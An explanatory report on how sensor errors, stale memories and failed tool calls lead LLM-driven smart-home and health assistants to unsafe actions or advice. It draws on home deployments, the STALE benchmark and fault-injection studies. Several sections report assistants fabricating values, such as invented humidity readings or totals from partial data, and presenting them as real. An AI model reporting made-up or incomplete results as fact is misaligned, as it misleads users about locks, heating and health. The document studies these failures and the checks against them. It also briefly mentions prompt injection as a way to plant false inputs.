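# Sensor errors and failed API calls as causes of unsafe behaviour in LLM-driven smart-home and wearable assistants

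## What does an LLM assistant know about the home or body it acts on?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next words of a passage. Since about 2023, developers have connected LLMs to household devices and health data, so a person can tell a speaker that the kitchen is dark and have the light turned on, or ask a chatbot why they slept badly last week. An assistant here means an LLM with software tools that reads sensors and either commands devices or advises a user. The model receives all its information about the room or the body as text, sometimes with an image, that other software has prepared. If that text is wrong, a sensible response to it can overheat a bedroom or tell a sick person that nothing is wrong.

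### The path of one request

In an invented but ordinary case, a baby's room has an electric heater on a remotely switched plug and a battery-powered thermometer on the windowsill. A parent in the kitchen says, "If the baby's room is cold, warm it up a bit."

The thermometer measures the air temperature at the windowsill, not at the cot, and sends the reading by radio to the hub. The hub is the local or cloud software that stores each device's last reported state and passes commands on. If the thermometer's battery dies at noon, the hub may still show the noon temperature at midnight.

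A request may never reach the language model. Home Assistant is open-source hub software that people run in their own homes, and its built-in voice agent, Assist, works from a fixed list of commands. According to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home*, Assist by default tries every command first and passes on to the model only those it cannot parse. Assist would handle "Turn on the kitchen light" itself, but it would probably pass on the parent's sentence, which includes "if" and "a bit".

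The harness sits between the hub and the model. It is the ordinary code that runs the model's tool calls and decides which results the model sees. A tool call is a structured request from the model to outside software, such as reading a thermostat or locking a door. Home Assistant's *LLM* documentation calls a set of such tools an LLM API. The harness typically begins by giving the model a partial list of what is in the house. Home Assistant limits the model to the entities (single devices or readings) that the user has exposed to it, and rules out administrative tasks. This sensibly limits the damage a model can do by mistake, but it also leaves the model unaware of a carbon monoxide detector that the user hasn't exposed.

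The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits how much an assistant can know about a home. In the forum thread *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, one user reports that 397 exposed entities filled the 8K window of a small model running on a home graphics card. Cutting the list to 94 fixed the problem, but someone had to choose which entities to keep. This is one person's experience, and large cloud models have far more room.

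The list may also hold names without current values. A reply in another forum thread, *LLM Static Context*, explains that values such as a lamp's brightness change regularly, so Home Assistant keeps them out of the model's standing instructions and the model has to make a tool call to get them. A comment in an early-2025 copy of Home Assistant's source code justifies an interface without any state information by saying that "actions don't care about the current state". That is roughly right for a lamp, since switching on a lamp that is already on does nothing, but it is wrong for the heater, because whether to switch it on depends almost entirely on the current temperature.

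When the model does call a sensor, the harness may return a line of text giving the room temperature as 16 degrees, without the time of measurement, the margin of error or the fact that the thermometer is by a window. Or the model may not receive the value at all. In the thread *Issues getting a local LLM to tell me temperatures, humidity, etc*, a user asked for "the temperature in the office" and was told it was unavailable, then asked for "the office temperature" and was told 19.1°C. The user had combined three office sensors into a single value and exposed it under exactly the name used in the second request.

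The language model then acts as the planner, choosing the next action from the text it has been given. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this step. The software put the user's command into a prompt with a description of the home's rooms, devices and sensors in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The model wrote back a plan in the same format, or a refusal if no device seemed relevant, and the software parsed and executed the plan. King and colleagues point out that such a plan depends on what things are called. The model can infer from the word "lamp" both what the device can do and what people use lamps for. So if the parent plugged the heater into a socket still labelled "lamp", the planner would treat the heater as a lamp.

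Finally, the hub sends the command to the plug, the plug returns an acknowledgement, and the assistant reports that it has turned on the heater. The acknowledgement shows that the command arrived, but not that it took effect, so the assistant would give the same report even if the heater's own switch were off.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build such systems, describes an agent's operation as a loop. At each step the system takes an observation *o* from the environment and retrieves relevant information *m* from its memory. The model then draws a proposed action *a* from a probability distribution π(*a* | *o*, *m*), a validator checks the proposal, and the system executes it. The distribution depends on the environment only through *o* and *m*. If one bedroom is at 16 degrees and another is at 27 with a thermometer stuck on 16, both produce the same *o*, and with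 the same *m* the model chooses from the same distribution of actions in both. A more capable model does not help unless something else in *o* or *m* differs between the rooms, such as a second thermometer's reading or a record showing that the first reading has not changed for nine hours.

The validator Xu describes checks the form of a tool call and whether policy allows it, so it will stop a garbled or forbidden command. But it will pass a well-formed command to heat a room that is already too hot, unless it has its own source of information about the room.

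### Assistants that only advise

Data from a watch reaches a health chatbot by a similar path. The watch measures, its maker's software turns the signals into estimates such as hours of sleep, a store on the phone collects them (Apple Health on iPhones, Health Connect on Android), and the chatbot reads from the store. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, updated by the end of November 2026, ChatGPT cannot write anything back to Apple Health, Health Connect or a doctor's records. The user, rather than a device, carries out the chatbot's advice, for example by taking a rest day or deciding not to call the doctor.

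A person can notice when a chatbot's advice does not fit how they feel, which helps protect them from bad advice. This protection is weakest for users who came to the chatbot because they could not judge for themselves.

ChatGPT sees only the health data that each connected app shares, so it may never receive the sleep score a user reads in the Oura app, or it may work from a figure calculated differently. Users grant access category by category, syncing lags, and access to a medical provider's records can expire. Sometimes ChatGPT does not use connected data when the user expects it to. OpenAI suggests adding "@Health" to the message in that case, but a user who does not think of this may mistake general advice for personal advice. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that connected information may not be complete or current. Its example is a medication that stays on the list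 after the user has stopped taking it, an error that involves no broken device or failed call.

Advising and acting overlap somewhat. ChatGPT may send a health update without being asked when it detects a new trend in the user's data, so a run of bad watch readings alone could start a worrying conversation. OpenAI also describes ChatGPT using another connected service, with extra checks, to send a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. The distinction is still useful because an assistant that commands devices can do harm before anyone reads its output.

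### What a fixed rule does instead

The rule "if smoke, then alarm" has one input, one threshold and one output, so an engineer can list on a single sheet what may go wrong with it (a dirty detector, a flat battery, a badly set threshold, a dead siren, burnt toast) and test each item. Renaming the hallway doesn't affect how the rule behaves. A language model's input is whatever text the surrounding software has assembled, including device names, earlier conversation and the user's phrasing, and nobody can list every form that text might take. The same text can also lead to different actions on different days, because the model draws its action from a distribution.

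Language models are useful in smart homes because fixed rules handle context poorly. *AI agents for the smart home*, a June 2024 post from Home Assistant, gives the example of a front door that opens at night while everyone is home. It is hard to write a rule that correctly judges whether this is suspicious in every household, and the post suggests that a language model "might just do the trick". King and colleagues built Sasha for requests like "make it cozy" or "help me sleep better", which name no device or setting. A model can, in principle, interpret a smoke reading in light of the fact that the oven is on and somebody is frying fish, but the same ability means it can wrongly attribute smoke from a real fire to cooking.

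Home Assistant warned in that post that a model can make things up and present them as truth, leaving the user to find out what is true. Its sample automation used a model to skip country songs, where a mistake would matter much less than it would with a door lock. The later post on local AI likewise praises users' freedom to keep AI out of "mission-critical things".

A model can write a rule that ordinary software then runs, or it can supply a value that a rule reads. *Gemini for Home*, Google's launch announcement for its household assistant, gives an example of the first, in which a user describes an automation that turns on the porch lights and locks the front door at sunset. A mistake in such a rule will repeat every evening, but someone can read the rule and correct it. The second arrangement is harder to inspect. One of Home Assistant's own examples sends a camera snapshot of a chicken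 coop to a model every five minutes, asks how many birds are inside, and stores the answer as a sensor value. The template requires a number, so a fogged lens and an empty coop could both produce zero. Any rule that uses the value then depends on a language model's guess that isn't labelled as one.

Early tests of LLM planners examined how well they understand requests. King and colleagues had 20 people judge plans from LLM prototypes, in a study that covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now several generations old. They found seven common types of failure, and seven more people then tried their system, Sasha, in a test home. Home Assistant compared Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o with its own sentence matching in a simulated home, where a file specifies the state of every device, so the stored state is correct by construction. Neither project set out to measure how a planner copes with bad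 inputs, such as a wrong thermometer reading.

### Unsafe outcomes, and the failures behind them

Four outcomes count as unsafe. In a harmful action, the assistant makes a device do something dangerous, such as heating a nursery that is already hot. In a missed hazard, the assistant neither reports a danger nor acts on it. In a false alarm, the assistant reports a normal situation as a hazard, and people gradually learn to mute the alerts. The fourth outcome, found mainly in assistants that give advice, is harmful advice or false reassurance that leads the user to do something risky or fail to get help. An assistant that reports hazards more readily will usually miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms.

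A failed call can be loud or silent. A loud failure returns an error, a refusal or a timeout, so the planner has evidence in its text that something went wrong, though it may still guess. A silent failure returns a plausible but wrong or incomplete result, with no such evidence. The harness can also turn a loud failure into a silent one. For example, if a thermometer does not respond and the code fills in the last stored value without flagging it, the planner receives a reading of 16 degrees instead of a timeout.

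*Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google announced a fix for a bug in its household assistant, which would sometimes say that nothing was playing when a user told it to stop the music. The article gives no cause, so the fault may have been anywhere between the speaker and the planner. A user can hear that the music is still playing, but no sound would reveal a wrong answer to "Are my doors locked?", which is one of Google's own sample questions.

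The failures described so far are accidents, such as flat batteries, dropped connections and server timeouts. In an attack, somebody chooses the false reading or plants instructions in text that the model will read (prompt injection). The planner may be unable to tell an attack from an accident, because both can produce the same wrong number, but the remedies differ. A second thermometer protects well against a flat battery, since two batteries rarely run out in the same hour, but much less well against someone who can feed false values to both thermometers.

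### Products in late 2026

Assistants that can command devices are on sale or free to install. Home Assistant has let models from OpenAI and Google control devices since June 2024. Outside apps such as ChatGPT or Claude can now also read the state of the home and operate its devices through a connection described in Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* documentation.

Google began introducing Gemini for Home in autumn 2025. In late November 2026, Keverenge still described its users as Early Access users. Switching to it has been optional so far, but Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* that it will fully replace the older Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, so even people who never chose a language model for their speaker will have one.

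Amazon's counterpart, Alexa+, is further along. By October 2026 it was free for all Prime members on Echo devices, tablets, the app and the web, according to Hively's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026). The Indian version, which entered early access in September, also controls smart-home devices, according to Business Standard's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to India with Hindi support, free early access*.

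OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT, which advises users, for adults in the United States on 23 July 2026, at first on the web and iPhones. By the end of November it was still rolling out on Android and the desktop app, and was open to eligible users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude has let paying users import Apple Health and Health Connect data since January.

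The path from sensor to action is best documented for Home Assistant, whose code is public. Applying the same path to Gemini for Home and Alexa+ involves some inference, since Google's launch announcement lists what users can ask for but not how a lock's state reaches the model. The general path is very unlikely to differ much, because a lock's state has no other way to reach a model in a data centre. ChatGPT and Claude now work with both wearables and smart homes, so the same chatbot can comment on a user's heart rate and, if the user has connected it to Home Assistant, switch on the heater.

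## How do sensor readings go wrong before the model sees them?

A nursery thermometer may show 16 degrees in a 27-degree room because the sensor is inaccurate, because its new readings no longer reach the hub, or because it is correctly measuring a cold windowsill. Engineers tend to classify sensor faults by their effect on the data rather than by cause, because later software receives only the data.

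### The main kinds of fault

*Fault Matters* (2019), a paper on detecting faults in networked sensors, writes a reading as

*f* = α + β*x* + η

where *x* is the correct value, α is a constant offset, β is a gain factor that stretches or shrinks the signal, and η is random noise. A perfect thermometer would have α and η at zero and β at one.

Random noise might make the temperature reading in a steady 21-degree room flicker between 20.8 and 21.2 degrees. This rarely matters unless a rule switches the heater at exactly 21, and averaging a few readings removes most of the noise. Averaging does not remove a constant bias (α). For example, a thermometer above a radiator may read three degrees too high all winter. A gain error (β) grows with the level being measured, so a humidity sensor might be nearly right in dry air but read far too low in a steamy bathroom.

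Bias is especially hard to spot when the biased sensor also controls the heating. A thermostat that reads two degrees low heats the room until its own reading reaches the target of 20 degrees, so the log shows 20 when the room is at 22. A language model that checked the log would conclude that the heating was working well. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites research on heating and ventilation systems in which the control loop can mask this kind of fault.

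Drift is a bias that grows over time. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on making smart-home devices resilient to faults, defines it as a reading that equals the true value until some moment τ and after that is off by an error *d*(*k* − τ). An air-quality sensor near a cooker might drift as grease collects on it, reading slightly lower each month. The terms are not standard, though. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset, so figures for drift from different papers may describe different faults.

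A stuck sensor keeps sending the same value for longer than it should, and *Tureis* notes that this value may lie within the normal range. *IoTRepair* (2020) describes the effects of such faults in homes that run on fixed rules. A temperature sensor stuck at a low value keeps the heater on. A stuck smoke detector sounds the alarm and unlocks the door when there is no smoke, so anyone can enter the house.

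In a dropout, no value arrives. If the hub keeps showing the last value it received, the dropout becomes a stale reading, which was correct when taken but may no longer be. It can also be hard to tell why a sensor has gone silent. Heydarian, Campbell and Beling describe battery-free sensors that run on light or other energy from their surroundings. These sensors go dormant when there is no energy to collect, and they have little power to spare for diagnostics. In a shuttered holiday home, a healthy sensor of this kind would look the same as a broken one.

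The last kind of fault is a wrong proxy, where the sensor works but people misinterpret its output. The motion sensors in *The effect of COVID-19 on the home behaviours*, a study of households affected by dementia, send a yes-or-no signal when they detect movement within nine metres, then pause for a set time before they can send another. Such a sensor may detect a large dog but miss a person reading quietly in an armchair. *A Survey of Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2021) describes a motion sensor above a bed, which stops measuring bed use once somebody moves the bed.

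Software often adds its own inferences to sensor readings. *Remote Passive Sensing of Older Adults' Activities and Function* describes a research platform that calculates time away from home by checking for movement between one use of the door and the next. For a person living alone this is fairly easy to interpret, but for a couple it gives only the time when both are out. The hours of sleep that a watch reports are also a proxy. Readings can also be attributed to the wrong appliance. *Dealing with Data Quality in Smart Home Environments* (2016) quotes the support team of Linear, a Flemish energy project, on families who moved their measuring plugs around until the "fridge" plug showed the behaviour of a television. A planner asked to save power overnight in that house might leave the television on and cut off the fridge.

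### How often it happens in real homes

Researchers have good figures for missing data, weaker ones for impossible values, and almost none for readings that are wrong but plausible. The numbers below come from real homes, but none of the studies involved a language model.

*The IDEAL household energy dataset* (Pullinger, Kilgour and colleagues, 2021) describes sensors in 255 homes around Edinburgh, which took part for an average of 286 days. The base station in the average home received 76% of the readings it should have, even though the team had turned away homes likely to have poor radio reception, checked each sensor's signal on installation and watched for failures on a dashboard. Flat batteries explain little of the loss, because only about 31 of the 3,665 sensor boxes had a battery failure. The room sensors sent a temperature every 12 seconds, so scattered losses would hardly matter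 to an assistant, but an outage of several days would.

In the same homes, 202 boxes (5.5%) sent at least one value outside the limits the team had set. This count is a poor guide to bias, because the team assumed the room thermometers met their manufacturers' specifications and did not check them against a calibrated instrument. A thermometer that always read three degrees low would have been counted as accurate.

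The German pilot in *Dealing with Data Quality in Smart Home Environments* had an even lower rate of visible errors. In six homes, over periods of up to three years, only 0.004% of cumulative energy readings were anomalous, meaning that the running total fell when it should only rise. The paper suggests that most of these were correct readings that arrived out of order. Two sensors reported more than 1,300 volts at some point, although Germany's mains supply is about 230 volts. Downtime was a much bigger problem, and one home's gateway, the box that collects the readings, was down for three weeks in October 2013.

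*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Successful Residential Sensing Deployments* (Hnat, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) also traces most lost data to failures of shared equipment. The team measured losses in sensor-days (one sensor silent for one day) in four American homes over seven months. By their totals, about 85% of the loss came from the failure of a gateway or of a whole group of sensors that shared a radio bridge or software, and only about 3% came from dead batteries. One failed hard drive caused the loss of 5,590 sensor-days. Sensors that plugged into the wall were 2.3 times as likely to lose power as those on batteries, because people, pets and a robotic vacuum cleaner pulled out the plugs. The team ran more than 500 sensors in about half a dozen houses and had just one day in several months without a failure.

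Studies of older or ill people are closer to situations where a missed reading could do harm. *Feasibility of Deploying Home-Based Digital Technology, Environmental Sensors, and Web-Based Surveys* followed nine older adults for an average of 219 days. Motion and contact sensors produced data on 89.5% of days and bed mats on 71.7%. Most outages occurred because the small computer acting as the hub went offline. A review, *Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia*, includes one set of sensors that transmitted 96.2% of their data and lost the rest to Wi-Fi outages. Household smart meters did much worse in *Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (2026), delivering 20.2% of the intended 15-minute records.

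People in the home also cause dropouts. *The SERENADE project* (2025), which monitors patients for signs of cognitive decline, describes one who found the sleep sensor under the mattress and unplugged it after forgetting what it was, probably because of the decline it was meant to detect.

Much of this equipment was experimental or is now old, so a new commercial sensor may well be more reliable. But the research homes had technicians watching for failures, which ordinary households lack. It seems safe to assume that a home with dozens of sensors will often have at least one that is not reporting, and that occasionally all of them will stop at once.

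### What disappears when a reading becomes text

The harness may give the model only "21.9 °C", even if the hub has recorded when the value last changed and the manufacturer has published an error range.

A model may make up missing context. In the thread *Issues getting a local LLM to tell me temperatures, humidity, etc*, a Home Assistant user running the small model Llama 3.2 asked for the office temperature. The model replied that the temperature was unavailable, then added that the sensor data indicated 21.9°C but was "not providing real-time updates or notifications". It also called the kitchen temperature unavailable, although the user could see a current reading in that sensor's entry, so the model had apparently invented a fault. This is one person's experience with a model from 2024, and a larger model would probably do better.

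Home Assistant has two standard labels for a missing value, "unavailable" and "unknown". "Unavailable" generally means the hub cannot reach the device or the service behind it. "Unknown" means the hub has an entry for the sensor but no value, perhaps because the hub has just restarted and the sensor has not reported yet. Neither label shows the cause or how long the problem has lasted. Even when the hub displays a number, it may be the last value from a sensor that has stopped working.

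Any calculation that users build on top of a sensor must also preserve statuses such as "unknown". Home Assistant began to allow this for template binary sensors, which use a user-defined formula to produce a yes-or-no value, in version 2025.8, according to the changelog. If a formula for detecting leaks can only return "yes" or "no", it must return one of them even when the leak detector sends no data, and "no" is dangerous because it could hide a real leak.

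Matter, a connection standard that Apple, Google and Amazon support, gives the hub better evidence. When the hub subscribes to a value, a minimum and a maximum reporting interval are set. The device reports changes no more often than the minimum allows, and it must send a report by the end of the maximum interval even if nothing has changed. If no report arrives by then, the device or the network has failed. Regular reports show that the device's radio and software are running, but not that its temperature sensor still works, so a thermometer stuck on 16 can keep reporting on time.

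Gladys Assistant, another open-source hub, provides a more worrying example than the invented fault. On 31 July 2026 a user, Jluc (2026), reported that its AI had given a humidity reading for a kitchen with no sensor. The figure, 52.3%, looked plausible because it fell between the 52.0% it gave for the living room and the 52.5% for the bathroom. The last six values in the answer, including those for two balconies, rise in steps of only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, so the model may have made up more than the kitchen's. Jluc does not name the model. According to Gladys Assistant's *New AI architecture*, the developer had switched the agent from Mistral Small 3.2 to Gemma 4 after reaching the limits of the Mistral model.

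The next day the developer opened a proposal to change the code. It adds an age such as "12min", "3h" or "6d" to every reading the model receives. When a search for devices finds nothing, the model gets "no device is configured" instead of an empty list, and a new instruction tells it never to estimate missing data. The proposal includes tests of the age calculation, but no measurement of how the model's answers change.

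It is unclear whether users have this change. The thread shows the proposal as open, and Gladys Assistant's *Gladys 4.86*, an August release announcement, counts 68 merged proposals in one week without listing them. The change takes little work and addresses a real gap, but the age may also be wrong. The proposal treats a reading dated in the future as fresh, on the reasonable assumption that two clocks disagree slightly. If a sensor's clock were a day fast, its last reading would look new for a full day after the sensor stopped working.

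### Remembered facts go stale too

Many assistants also store facts from earlier conversations, and these can go out of date just as temperature readings can. Suppose a user says in March that the back bedroom is empty, then in June asks for advice on choosing a cot for it. The user never retracts the first statement, but an assistant that keeps the heating off because the room is "empty" is acting on stale information.

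*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 400 scenarios, each with an old statement and a later one that makes it invalid without openly contradicting it. A language model generated the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The two statements appear within unrelated conversation of up to 150,000 tokens (the word pieces a model reads). Half of the score comes from scenarios in which both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half comes from scenarios in which a change in one fact invalidates another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

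Each scenario comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). Another wrongly assumes that it does, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, which the model can answer well only if it applies the new information unprompted. A language model marked the answers, and its verdicts matched human verdicts 95.8% of the time.

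The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. In each pair, the first figure measures changes to the same fact and the second measures knock-on effects.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
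| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| CUPMEM, using GPT-4o-mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best ordinary model. It nearly always recognised an outdated fact of the first type when asked about it, but usually accepted the fact when the user's question assumed it was still true. This matters in a home because people's requests often contain assumptions. For example, "Keep the heating off in the empty bedroom" assumes that the bedroom is empty.

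LightMem, a memory add-on, retrieved the newer statement for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. LightMem had stored both the old and new statements and rarely marked the old one as needing an update.

When new information arrives, a prototype called CUPMEM marks each memory as active or stale, and it can record that the current state is unknown. This is much like putting a quality flag on a sensor reading. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests. The same team designed the test and the prototype, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

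*STALE* used invented conversations and no devices. The newest model it tested dates from March 2026, so current models may score higher. An age label would also help less with memories than with temperatures, because a ten-year-old note about a penicillin allergy probably still matters, while a one-year-old note about a broken leg probably does not.

### Checks before the model reads anything

Ordinary code can catch many sensor faults before a reading reaches the model, and it applies the same test every time. Each of the usual checks misses some kinds of fault, so a home needs several of them.

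An age limit rejects readings that are too old for an assistant to act on, and the right limit depends on the action. Hnat and colleagues treated a sensor that reports on a schedule as down after it had been silent for about five times its normal interval. Motion sensors report only when something moves, so the team allowed them 36 hours of silence. During that time, silence could mean that the house is empty, the sensor has failed, or someone is lying injured on the floor.

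An age limit on readings also misses a stuck thermometer that keeps transmitting, and it can accept old readings as new if they arrive late. The sensors in *IoT-Based Home Monitoring* store their data during a network failure and send it afterwards. This works well for keeping records: in 8,970 sensor-days, the project found only 17 transmission failures that outlasted the sensors' one day of storage. But the gateways in the German pilot stamped each message with its time of arrival. If a home combined the two designs, a temperature recorded yesterday could arrive this morning with today's timestamp.

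A range check rejects readings outside plausible limits. Pullinger and colleagues set aside humidity readings below 1% or above 110% and room temperatures above 60 °C. The check misses any error that stays within the limits, such as a thermometer that shows 16 °C in a room at 27 °C. It can also hide a real emergency, because a room on fire will exceed 60 °C. An energy study can reasonably move such readings to a separate file, but an assistant should receive them with a warning that they are outside the normal range.

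Software that caps a reading has a similar effect. ESPHome, open-source software for home-made sensors, previously capped its air-quality index at 301 on the American scale, according to its August release notes (ESPHome, 2026). A reading of 301 already counts as hazardous, so the cap would have hidden any further rise but not the danger itself.

A limit on the rate of change catches sudden jumps. One thermometer in the German pilot fell steadily for three hours to −18.9 °C and then stopped reporting. The paper suggests that someone had put it in a freezer. A rate check would have flagged it, although the thermometer was probably accurate. The same check misses slow drift and stuck sensors, because neither makes the reading change too fast. A separate rule can look for too little change, but it will sometimes flag a working sensor in a closed, unheated room.

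Comparing a sensor with a second one can expose bias and drift, which the other checks mostly miss. This works badly when the two sensors measure different spots. The Home Assistant user's model listed both 19.0 and 21.9 degrees for the office, which might mean a sensor was faulty or just near a computer. With three sensors, taking the median (the middle value) discards a reading that is far off. Adding sensors doesn't help if the same fault affects them all, and *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* notes that faults can hit several channels together. If the gateway fails and the hub keeps the last values, every thermometer reading in the house will be out of date, but the readings may still agree.

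Stricter limits also raise more false alarms. Hnat and colleagues first sent failure alerts by email but came to ignore them because so many were false or concerned brief interruptions. When they repeated the emails every ten minutes, spam filters blocked most of them. Projecting the critical alerts onto a laboratory wall worked only while the team kept looking at it. Families are unlikely to tolerate false alarms better than these researchers, who needed the data for their own work.

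When a reading fails a check, the harness can give the model an explicit "no valid reading", ideally with the reason and the time of the last good value. This keeps the model from mistaking a missing reading for a measurement, but it doesn't help with faults that every check misses, such as a steady bias in a room with one thermometer. Other code can also remove the message before it reaches the model. ESPHome's release notes warn users with custom code for Modbus, a protocol common in heating equipment, that a number may now be absent, and advise them to add either a check or ".value_or(0)", which replaces a missing number with zero. If the missing number were a nursery's temperature, the planner would receive a false reading of freezing.

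## How does a failed data request become a confident wrong answer?

Suppose a house has six outside doors, each with a sensor that reports whether the door is locked. Somebody asks the assistant whether the house is locked. The assistant requests readings from all six sensors, but the tool returns only four, all "locked". The assistant says the house is locked, but the back door, whose reading was missing, is unlocked.

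Every reading the model received was correct and the request produced no error, but the model wrongly treated four doors as all the doors. If the request had returned an error, such as a timeout, the model would more likely have reported that it could not check.

Several parts of the system could have left out the two doors. A radio bridge may have failed, the user may never have exposed those sensors to the assistant, or the harness may have truncated a long list. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, argues for treating a silent failure as a property of the whole chain from model to tool, because the tool is not always at fault. It also points out that partial results, unlike errors, stay available for later reasoning. Here, the assistant might later rely on the four locked doors when deciding to arm the alarm.

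Researchers have studied this problem mainly with files, databases and commercial web services rather than locks and thermometers. The model receives much the same kind of text in both cases, so the same kinds of error probably occur in a home. The reported percentages probably don't apply there, because they depend on the tasks and faults each team chose.

### What agents do when a tool fails

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke tools and recorded what happened. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, gives an agent (a language model that uses tools to work through a task) eight tools for jobs such as reading files, querying a database, fetching data from a local web server and doing arithmetic. The files and databases are real, so a protected file produces the operating system's own error message. Each of the 30 tasks needs two to seven tool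 calls and has a known right answer, with a second way to reach it if the first fails.

The team used nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared half the time when the agent tried again. The other six never cleared: denied permission, a missing login, a missing file, a failed command, garbled output and a partial result. The team ran four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) on each task three times with every fault that fitted it, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

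Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the right one. It marked an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. In one fabricated answer, the tool had returned half the rows. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the right figure was 48,750.

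DeepSeek-V4 reached the right answer in 68% of its faulted runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 19%. Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku recovered in 63% of runs, almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but its fabrication rate of 19% was more than three times as high. An assistant that usually gets the right answer may therefore still be bad at recognising when it hasn't.

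The table gives the results for each fault, as percentages of runs by all four models together.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Garbled output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Command failed | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
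| Not found | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Denied permission disrupted tasks the most because agents almost never found a way around it, but in 78.1% of those runs they failed honestly. Partial results led to far more correct answers, but also far more false ones. The 38.3% rate of false answers is probably too low for data that was really incomplete, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the tool had only one row to return.

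Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of failure depends more on the fault than on the model. The table supports this for partial results, but the general claim is weaker than it sounds. By their own calculation, the type of fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Other factors, such as the particular task, explain most of it.

Other fault-injection studies have found the same weakness. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) finds that silent failures are the hardest for agents to handle. It cites similar results from ToolMaze, a benchmark in which agents recovered least often from faults with no error signal, apparently because they trusted the corrupted outputs too much.

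### Silent ingestion

In RetryRealistic, agents that kept retrying a failed call fabricated less often than agents that retried it little or not at all. One might expect the opposite, since repeated retries fill the context with error messages and use up the agent's steps. When the fault never cleared, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. Agents that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%.

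Kaynar and colleagues call the usual mechanism silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it, without repeating the call or flagging a problem. When a fault returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more often helps. It is unlikely to have helped much in this testbed, because a repeated call returned the same bad data.

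The comparison of retry counts can't prove the mechanism, because an obvious error makes agents more likely both to retry and to report honestly. A second experiment isolated the effect of the reply by damaging the same call at the same point in each of 27 tasks and varying only what came back. A misleading partial result led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for a message that the data was unavailable.

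The difference in fabrication rates between partial data and denials varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs after partial data and in none after a denial. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% of runs after partial data and 33% after a denial, so a clear error message may do little to prevent fabrication by the small models that people run on home computers.

The experiment also included a valid but empty result, which led to fabrication in 19.8% of runs. In a home, the danger of an empty result depends on the question. If the assistant asks the hub for a list of all doors, an empty list is obviously wrong. If it asks only for unlocked doors, an empty list is also the correct result for a secure house, so a failed search looks the same as every door being locked. A harness can reduce this risk by always requesting every door with its state and letting the model pick out the unlocked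 ones.

### Prompts, reasoning and a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues first tried the simplest remedy, a short instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% and barely affected the number of correct answers. Most of the benefit came from faults that returned an explicit error. After denied permission, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%, but after partial results it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that has added up only half the rows treats the result as a real total, so it does not apply the instruction.

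*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a much better result from a prompt, which cut dishonest answers by an order of magnitude across a range of subjects held out during development. The two findings are compatible because, in that benchmark, the tool returned nothing usable and the agent had no other way to get the value, so a model that followed the prompt only had to notice that it had no answer. The same paper examined nine widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails, so a developer who wants the model to report failures honestly has to write that instruction.

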